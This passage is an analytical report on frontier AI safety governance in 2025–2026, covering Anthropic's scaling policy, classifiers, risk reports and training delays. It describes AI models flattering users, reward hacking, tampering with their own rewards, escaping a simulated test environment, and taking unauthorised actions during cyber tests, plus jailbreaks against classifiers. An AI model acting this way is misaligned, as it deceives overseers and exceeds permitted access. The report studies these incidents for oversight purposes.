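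Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and manipulative, according to the Japanese incident list *Remember Who Did What*. This allegation seems to concern the original launch in May 2024, so the testers' doubts about HH do not prove it. In October 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users about the adequacy of its safety testing while weakening safeguards for profit, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. No court had established the states' claims when they sued, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge as 8 states allege ChatGPT harms* (2026).

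These cases may eventually produce better evidence than OpenAI or its critics have published. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Internal messages from April 2025 could show what the testers wrote and who overruled them.

OpenAI took much longer to give up GPT-4o than to withdraw HH. It tried to retire the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers after an outcry. It later set a retirement date of February 13, 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, that officials also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.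 If those people are right, concern about harm contributed to the final decision, but by then retiring the model would upset far fewer users.

### How far the case carries over

The damage was serious for some users but far below what OpenAI's framework calls severe harm. OpenAI could undo the release because the model ran on OpenAI's own systems and the previous version was still available. It found the fault quickly because HH's replies were absurd enough that people posted screenshots of them. GG was less obviously sycophantic, and it stayed in use for months. Releasing a model and watching for complaints works poorly for faults that users enjoy or don't notice, and it offers no protection when the first failure does damage that a rollback can't reverse.

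## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a gate applied in 2025 and a pause pledge withdrawn in 2026

If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, its developer cannot undo the damage by restoring an earlier version. Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for dangers of this kind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the pledge Anthropic made in the first version, from September 2023, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. If a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop until the safeguards caught up, whatever its competitors were doing.

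Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Before May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, which combined training to refuse dangerous requests with defences against opportunistic theft of a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's protections. ASL-3 adds defences against more sophisticated attackers, but not those backed by a state. One threshold for ASL-3 is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

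### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some proxy tasks for weapons work. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold.

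Anthropic also ran trials to measure how much its models help people plan an attack. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic chose the internet as the baseline because anyone can already use it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, contracted through SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

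A trial this small can reveal a large effect but can't measure a small one well, since each participant accounts for a tenth or more of the group's average. Participants also only planned on paper, which is easier than laboratory work, so good plans may overstate the danger. But two days may be too short to show how much a patient user could gain, since Anthropic expected a real attempt to take weeks or months. After this and other tests, Anthropic still could not say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

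### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

Under the rule in *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic must apply the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below that threshold. The second condition puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to release a model under the lower standard. Because tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive, releasing it under ASL-2 would have required better evidence. If the rule had covered only models shown to be dangerous, staff who wanted protections would have had to prove the danger.

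This also removes a reason to test slowly or badly, because a company that knows less about its model has more obligations. Anthropic observed that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. A rule that required proof of danger before safeguards applied would therefore tend to leave models unprotected when the danger was growing.

Some precautions taken under this approach will turn out to be unnecessary. If Opus 4 was safe enough under ASL-2, Anthropic used extra computing power and refused some legitimate requests unnecessarily. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests supported that. Someone must also decide how much doubt warrants extra precautions, and Anthropic did not treat its later doubts about Opus 4.6 as sufficient.

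### What ASL-3 required

The main new safeguard was a set of "Constitutional Classifiers", separate language models that scan users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses, and generated artificial examples of each. It also ran slower monitoring after the fact, searched black markets for ways around the classifiers, and exempted vetted users with a legitimate need.

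Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's protections on most questions in a field. It believed an amateur would need answers to dozens of questions, so a trick that worked once would not help much. It offered $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and aimed to patch simpler weaknesses within one to ten days.

The best evidence that the classifiers worked came from a public challenge on an earlier version, which blocked questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Only four of them got past on all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average. But the classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to beat.

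The policy required protections "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It set no numerical threshold, which was fair because no solid statistics exist on how often people use AI to make such weapons. Still, Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had passed.

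Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Staff now needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and company computers blocked unapproved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft.

The security standard included an unusually concrete safety budget. It anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, which is barely within that range and includes "security-adjacent" roles, a flexible category. Still, a manager who wanted to hire more security staff could cite a figure in the conditions for releasing a model.

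Anthropic was less exact about computing power, reporting only that the classifiers added "moderate compute overhead". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version that needs much less. A detector that uses very little compute checks every exchange, and a larger classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, acts as a second stage. The new version's overhead is 3.5% of the previous generation's. If the old classifiers had added 20% to the compute needed to run Claude, to take an invented figure, the new ones would add 0.7%. The new version refuses 0.05% of queries in ordinary use.

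### Safeguards built before the finding

Anthropic could apply ASL-3 without a long delay because it had started preparing early. It outlined the planned safeguards in October 2024. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had improved somewhat on the weapons tests, it decided to protect its next leading model to the higher standard whether or not tests showed that the model needed it. It then ran a bug bounty on the new classifiers, which it had applied to 3.7 Sonnet.

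Anthropic had already done most of the engineering for ASL-3 by the time it had to decide whether to apply the standard to Opus 4. Applying it then meant paying for the extra computing and accepting that some requests would be wrongly refused. If the work had started only after the tests, the staff who favoured ASL-3 would have had to argue for holding back a finished model, perhaps for months, because of a danger they could not demonstrate, and they might well have lost.

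The case is also limited as evidence because Anthropic's safeguards were ready when it applied the gate. Anthropic did not have to show that it would keep a finished model off the market while it built them, as the 2023 pledge would have required if they had not been ready.

### The change to the security standard

In May 2025, the month Anthropic first had to meet its ASL-3 standard, the company made one part of it easier to meet. On May 14, it changed a footnote about employees who might steal the model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

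The exclusion covers more people than the term "sophisticated insider" suggests, because Anthropic defines it as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The definition requires no special skill, and the people it covers are better placed than most to steal a model. The obvious criticism is that Anthropic narrowed the security requirement just before it had to meet it.

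Anthropic called the change a minor revision. In the revised footnote, it promised robust controls against other insiders and further improvements as it prepared for higher security levels. Requiring a second person's approval should also make theft harder for the employees excluded from the standard. These points partly defend the change, but even if it was impossible in 2025 to stop a determined employee with access to the weights, Anthropic could have kept the old wording and reported that it fell short. The timing doesn't prove that the release depended on the change, because the controls might have met the earlier standard too.

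### What replaced the pause pledge

Anthropic withdrew the general pledge on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans include the existing ASL-3 protections, but many of the hardest requirements are industry recommendations, including security that could withstand attempted theft by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

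An appendix still requires delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument about its own model. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their level of safety.

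Version 3.0 of the policy defined "highly capable" as able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons likely related to automated research. Doubling applies to the rate of growth, so if computing and better algorithms together normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

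Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic had to add protections because it was uncertain about Opus 4. Both of these conditions instead depend on clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing, so Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is uncertain about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

The appendix also doesn't require a delay in a close race if at least one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic's duty to delay always depends on competitors, whereas OpenAI's clause on rivals is an exception to a general rule. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which had always been true and is much weaker than a promise to pause.

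### Public goals and what became of them

Version 3.0 also introduced the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, whose goals Anthropic calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function". The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that many of the goals need people from different departments who report to different managers. A security project may need engineers whose manager wants them on a product. If the company has published a date, the security team can point to it, and a manager who refuses to release the engineers may cause a visible failure. Employees and the board also see an unredacted version.

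Anthropic gives its ASL-3 work as an example of this effect. But a release gate required that work, since Anthropic could not deploy a model that needed ASL-3 until the protections were ready. Missing a roadmap goal doesn't block anything, and Anthropic only has to report the miss in its updates. The table shows how Anthropic had graded the goals in those updates by October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Outcome or deadline |
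|---|---|
| Start experimental security projects | Met in April |
| Finish the first phase of those projects | Postponed from May 15 to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Report internally on data retention | Met in March, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met in July |
| Beat the bug bounty with internal testing | Met before the January 2027 deadline |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, which sets out how the models should behave | Partly carried out, then retired in October |
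| Automate investigations of attacks | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Keep and analyse central records of all critical AI development | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Improve security across the company | Due July 1, 2027, with areas added in October |
| Propose a policy on embedded outside evaluators | Added in October, due December 15, 2026 |
| Propose a policy on the pace of AI development | Added in October, due January 15, 2027 |

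Anthropic did not mark any goal as missed, but it came closest to missing the one on Claude's Constitution. It had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also checked a sample of its training data and rewards against the Constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had not caught. Stopping saves staff time, but a check for rare tampering would normally find nothing, so the lack of new findings is a weak reason to stop.

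Anthropic has promised to try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it has kept that promise, because a company can usually argue that staff who are behind schedule would be more useful on other work. But the updates record the original deadline and a reason for each change, which makes it harder to weaken a goal unnoticed.

### Risk Reports

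Version 3.0 also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain after its safeguards. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Under version 3.0, outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release.

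The second report, published on August 14, revealed that the ASL-3 gate had been incomplete from the beginning. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging. Outside firms vetted the contractors, but Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have been hired.

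Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the messages these people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring if the model flagged the right conversations. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it thought undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely than it had before. It changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" because it had not considered these platforms at the time.

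Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Version 3.0 of the policy does not require any spending, staffing or delay when the rating rises. The report can strengthen the case for resources inside the company, but someone still has to persuade the company to provide them.

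Anthropic had also changed its threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In February the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable attackers, but since May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expert skill. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to conclude that its models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger more closely, and a more precise threshold is easier to apply. But thezvi (2026) worried in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording ignored other ways a model could help.

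He was still pleased with the report overall, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. He also pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review but had not done so.

### The argument over the pledge

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the pledge was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. It also argued that nobody could yet specify the detailed tests and safeguards future models would need. GovAI gave the change qualified support because it considered honesty about constraints better than a commitment the company would not keep. It thought the overall benefit would depend on how Anthropic carried out the change and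 how other companies reacted.

Critics objected to the broken promise and to the company's motives. thezvi wrote that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In remarks carried in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she also argued that the company's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms.

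The timing strengthens the critics' case. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while models are far from dangerous, so it becomes valuable when a company would rather not keep it. Anthropic had admitted its doubts about Opus 4.6 only two weeks before it rewrote the policy. This does not show that a pause was close, since the threshold in question called for a written case about the risks of misaligned models. But the company could expect harder requirements as its models improved.

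Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but it supports a narrower change than the one the company made. Anthropic feared that a pause would leave less careful developers in front, but admitted that this had not yet happened. It could have kept the pledge and let the board and the Trust publicly waive it if that situation arose, which would have required the company to defend each decision not to pause. Version 3.0 already gives both bodies a similar vote on decisions that rest on marginal risk. Withdrawing the pledge made slowing down more a matter of choice, but it did not end Anthropic's willingness to do so, since the company accepted a six-week delay in 2026 and twice moved staff to safety work.

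## Anthropic's two transfers of staff to safety work in 2026

In April 2026, two months after it withdrew its pledge to pause, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers and some of its researchers to security and related work. In November it announced that it was moving more than 100 other people and had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic said neither transfer was a response to an accident.

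### The April transfer

Most of what outsiders know about April comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31. Anthropic's security team had decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, for three reasons. Its new model, Claude Mythos, was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal it. Staff were using AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, on a scale that the usual access controls and monitoring could not handle. The company was also adding infrastructure so quickly that a security effort of fixed size would fall behind.

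In early April the security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and the product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pre-training or RL to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

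In that time, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old shared systems and made unexpected behaviour on its machines easier to see.

The security team had the authority to take resources from other departments, which OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked. The exit criteria also helped, because a manager could not reclaim engineers by waiting for an end date. But Anthropic did not publish the criteria or explain what happened to the teams that had not met them by early summer, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

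Some later coverage made the transfer look like a response to events in July, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic described the transfer and its response to those events in the same post, and Axios covered the transfer under the headline *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause was a separate, later measure. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic stopped its higher-risk RL work on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents.

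The date matters because a company under public criticism has an obvious reason to move staff to security. In April, the security team had to use a forecast to get those engineers. Anthropic was defending its record when it published the post, so it had a motive to stress the earlier date. But the May roadmap update, which postponed two experimental security projects in favour of broader security work, supports that date. The broader work was probably the April effort. If so, the transfer took staff from other safety work as well as from products.

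The April effort left a serious gap. Anthropic concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A team could meet all its exit criteria without closing this gap, because nobody had included it in the work.

### The February rollback

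That spring, Anthropic also slowed its work on models because of faults in RL training. In RL, a model practises in "environments", each with a task and a method for deciding the reward. If the method is flawed, the model can earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if an environment rewards a program for passing five checks, the model might write one that recognises those checks and prints the expected answers. Further training then makes the model more likely to cheat.

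In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview. The model was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up in environments whose instructions did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

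Anthropic put safety ahead of speed here, but the conditions made that easy. Staff could read the evidence in the model's output, and they knew how much time the remedy would take. If the training run was due to last 60 days (an invented figure), three days would be 5% of it. Product teams also had little reason to object, since customers don't want a model that fakes its results or buries its answers in caveats.

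### The April freeze

By spring Anthropic had a harder problem. Its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to decide each case, and staff couldn't filter or fix faults as quickly as they appeared.

Suppose the monitors flag 100 environments a week and staff can settle 80. After ten weeks, 200 cases are waiting. If the company then adds no environments for four weeks, staff can clear the backlog, but it will start growing again when the halt ends unless the company has also sped up its reviews or started building better environments.

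Anthropic had also found that some training runs accidentally used the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries hard to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide its real reasoning from the people who monitor it. Anthropic traced the fault to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

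In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. All environments and rewards now had to follow an agreed specification, and each repaired environment had to be recertified before it could be used in another training run. The freeze did not necessarily stop training.

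During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. Some allowed reward hacking, but others were broken or misconfigured, so the share that taught models to cheat was smaller. The overall figure is still high, because these environments had already passed earlier checks.

The freeze dealt with findings that probably would not have delayed training if each had been raised separately. A single faulty environment is a weak reason to hold up a training run, and its owner can plausibly promise to fix it later. By stopping all changes together, Anthropic made one decision instead of arguing over each environment, and no team fell behind the others while it made repairs. Under the new certificates, a repaired environment also stayed out of training until someone had approved it. This shifted the burden of proof, much as the "cannot rule out" rule had done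 for Claude Opus 4.

To test what bad environments can do to a model, Anthropic later trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. It then ran the model through simulations in which another language model stood in for the computer systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own rewards, and gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

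The experiment is good evidence that heavy training on hackable tasks can make a model dangerous. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's belief that its spring work is a major reason its products behave better. The experiment used only bad environments, but these made up a small part of the ordinary training mix. A better test would compare a model trained on the full March mix with one trained on the repaired mix.

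### The flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also admitted that its reviewers had wrongly marked some automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company did not say how often this happened.

People who tried OpenAI's April 2025 version of GPT-4o had doubts about it even though the measurements looked good, whereas at Anthropic people overruled software that had given a correct warning. Requiring human judgement or an automated test therefore doesn't ensure that developers act on a correct warning. Whether they do also depends on what the person handling the warning stands to lose by upholding it.

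Anthropic did not explain the reviewers' mistakes, but the backlog suggests one possible cause. If nine flags in ten are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them will be right 90% of the time and will finish quickly. Upholding a flag takes a task out of training and makes work for the task's owner. Reviewers can then let faults through even if nobody has decided that speed matters more than safety.

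Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expected to work more closely with environment owners to make the monitors more precise. Owners know their tasks best, but they also have the most to gain from keeping those tasks in use. The company could check whether this incentive biases dismissals by having a second person review a random sample of dismissed flags and recording the error rate.

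### The delay announced in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in his November 30 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry should slow down enough to navigate safely. He still considered a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed legislation and described several steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily, without waiting for other companies.

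Anthropic's largest step was to delay the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. The company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It wanted time to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights. Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

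Small-scale internal research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

In the months before Amodei published the essay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, most of them from RL, pre-training and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were still moving when the essay came out.

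Anthropic had also set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. It was improving its RL environments and pre-training data, and checking whether major new algorithms were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number he thought was typical for AI-assisted searches across the industry. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many issues were serious, and a thorough search of even a fairly secure system could find many.

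Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, says that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Neither ABC News nor Mathur mentions this, so it needs better confirmation. If true, the pause would cost the company more in the short term than the training delay, because a model that is ready for release can start earning money at once. The same article says that Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, and restricted access to Mythos to vetted organisations.

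### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff may still use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei said that Anthropic could lengthen the period over time, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

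The wait is a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human involvement. If each model starts building the next one as soon as it is finished, people may have no time to study it first.

Anthropic loses much less than two weeks of research to the rule, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one (14 ÷ 1.2), so they lose about 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. The loss is therefore largest when a model is a large advance on the last one, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

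As Mathur describes it, the wait ends after a set time rather than when the model passes a test. Two weeks may be long enough for a standard set of evaluations but too short to investigate a strange result. Anthropic could then extend the wait, but someone would have to argue for the extension while colleagues were waiting to use the model. The rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so much of its effect also depends on how the company decides which models do.

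### How the two transfers differ

| | April | November |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The security team's judgement that exposure was growing faster than defences | A decision to meet a higher standard before training the next model |
| Who led or announced it | The security team directed it | The chief executive announced it |
| Staff | About 150 product engineers and an unknown number of researchers | Dozens already moved, with more than 100 others on their way |
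| Main work held back | Most new product features | Pre-training of the next model |
| Condition for ending | Unpublished exit criteria for each team | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress in January |
| Outside check | None that Anthropic described | Embedded evaluators, with incomplete access |

The two transfers involved similar numbers of staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the company's stock-market filing, as cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 150 engineers would be 2.8% of that total, and a larger share of the April workforce if the company was smaller then. The 100 or more people still moving in November are about 2%, and the dozens who moved before them bring the share to perhaps 3%.

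The November transfer probably slows improvement in Anthropic's models more than the April transfer did, because it takes people from the teams that train and run them. The April transfer mainly made customers wait for product features, while the models could keep improving.

The April transfer had stronger conditions for ending, because each team had its own criteria. The November delay depends on whether Anthropic is "satisfied", and a company eager to start training may be satisfied easily. Neither Mathur nor Mynavi News mentions conditions for the return of the transferred staff. They may have moved permanently, which would be a larger commitment than a temporary loan, or they may gradually return when the delay ends.

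It also matters who decides in January. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must now sign off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run. If so, one named official can refuse to sign, though that official works for the company. Anthropic has also promised that by January 15 it will propose a policy on the pace of AI development, and it could use that policy to state exact conditions for starting a training run.

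Outside scrutiny improved somewhat between the two transfers. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. They might see whether the promised security work is finished before training starts. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

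### What six weeks costs

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American competitor, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. If it were six to 12 months ahead of a Chinese competitor, the delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter.

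These fractions are upper limits because they assume Anthropic makes no progress during the six weeks. But its smaller research projects continue, and a run that starts in January can use their results. The model may arrive six weeks late and still be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

Anthropic's recent speed also makes the delay look smaller. ABC News reports that METR, the evaluation organisation, found Anthropic improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a year brings as much progress as 104 weeks did before, and a year with six weeks lost completely would still bring as much as 92.

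On the other hand, Anthropic saves little money by waiting. According to thezvi's account of the filing, the company has agreed to pay for most of its cloud computing even if it goes unused. It can put the spare chips to other uses, such as serving customers.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus that describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its protections against theft of model weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

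The filing also helps explain why a late model is expensive. More than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In an earlier draft, Anthropic said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also told investors there that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic's staff therefore have to compete for resources as Superalignment did, unsuccessfully, at OpenAI, although Anthropic's security team won in April.

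Anthropic also warned investors about going too fast. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that because Anthropic's models now contribute to its own research, AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which could also harm the business. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning shows how much a delay costs. But the warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't warned.

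Shareholders also have little power to prevent a delay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. These arrangements protect managers who choose to slow down but don't require managers to do so.

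The filing and the essay may describe the same delay, or Anthropic may have added a second one. Both concern pre-training of a new model and protection of its weights, and "at least six weeks" is more than a month. Freedom Bunker treats them as the same delay. But the filing reported in October that a delay had already happened, while Amodei counts the delay in his essay from November. If there was only one, investors could have read about it more than three weeks before the shares began trading.

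### Two criticisms

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after the largest public offering on record, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. A social media user quoted by Freedom Bunker accused the company of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the delay as moral restraint. The user thought Amodei wanted a legal speed limit so that competitors would have to wait for Anthropic to catch up.

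The critic gave no evidence that engineering problems had caused the delay. Anthropic had told investors in October that the reason was security, in a document where a false statement can bring legal liability. The transfer of senior staff also fits that explanation. Still, a company can be behind schedule and use the extra time for security. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing Anthropic's internal plans. The proposed speed limit would bind Anthropic too, so it would help the company only if its competitors stood to lose more.

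Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, but the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the six-week delay. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell that day. Some buyers may have cared more about this sign of Claude's commercial value than about the delay.

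The more serious criticism is that the steps are too small. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but he considers even its standards "woefully inadequate" for the danger. He sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if that belief were wrong. He concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down much on its own, and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI.

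The November measures are compatible with that plan. Anthropic will still use each new model, after two weeks, to help build the next one, and it still intends to start the next large training run in January. thezvi's objection is about whether the extra time is enough to make the next model safe. Amodei can fairly say that the delay hurts the company in a close race, but that doesn't answer the objection. Anthropic could answer it better by publishing a list of the security and alignment improvements it requires before training, then providing evidence in January that it has made them.

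## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: one released with limits, one shelved

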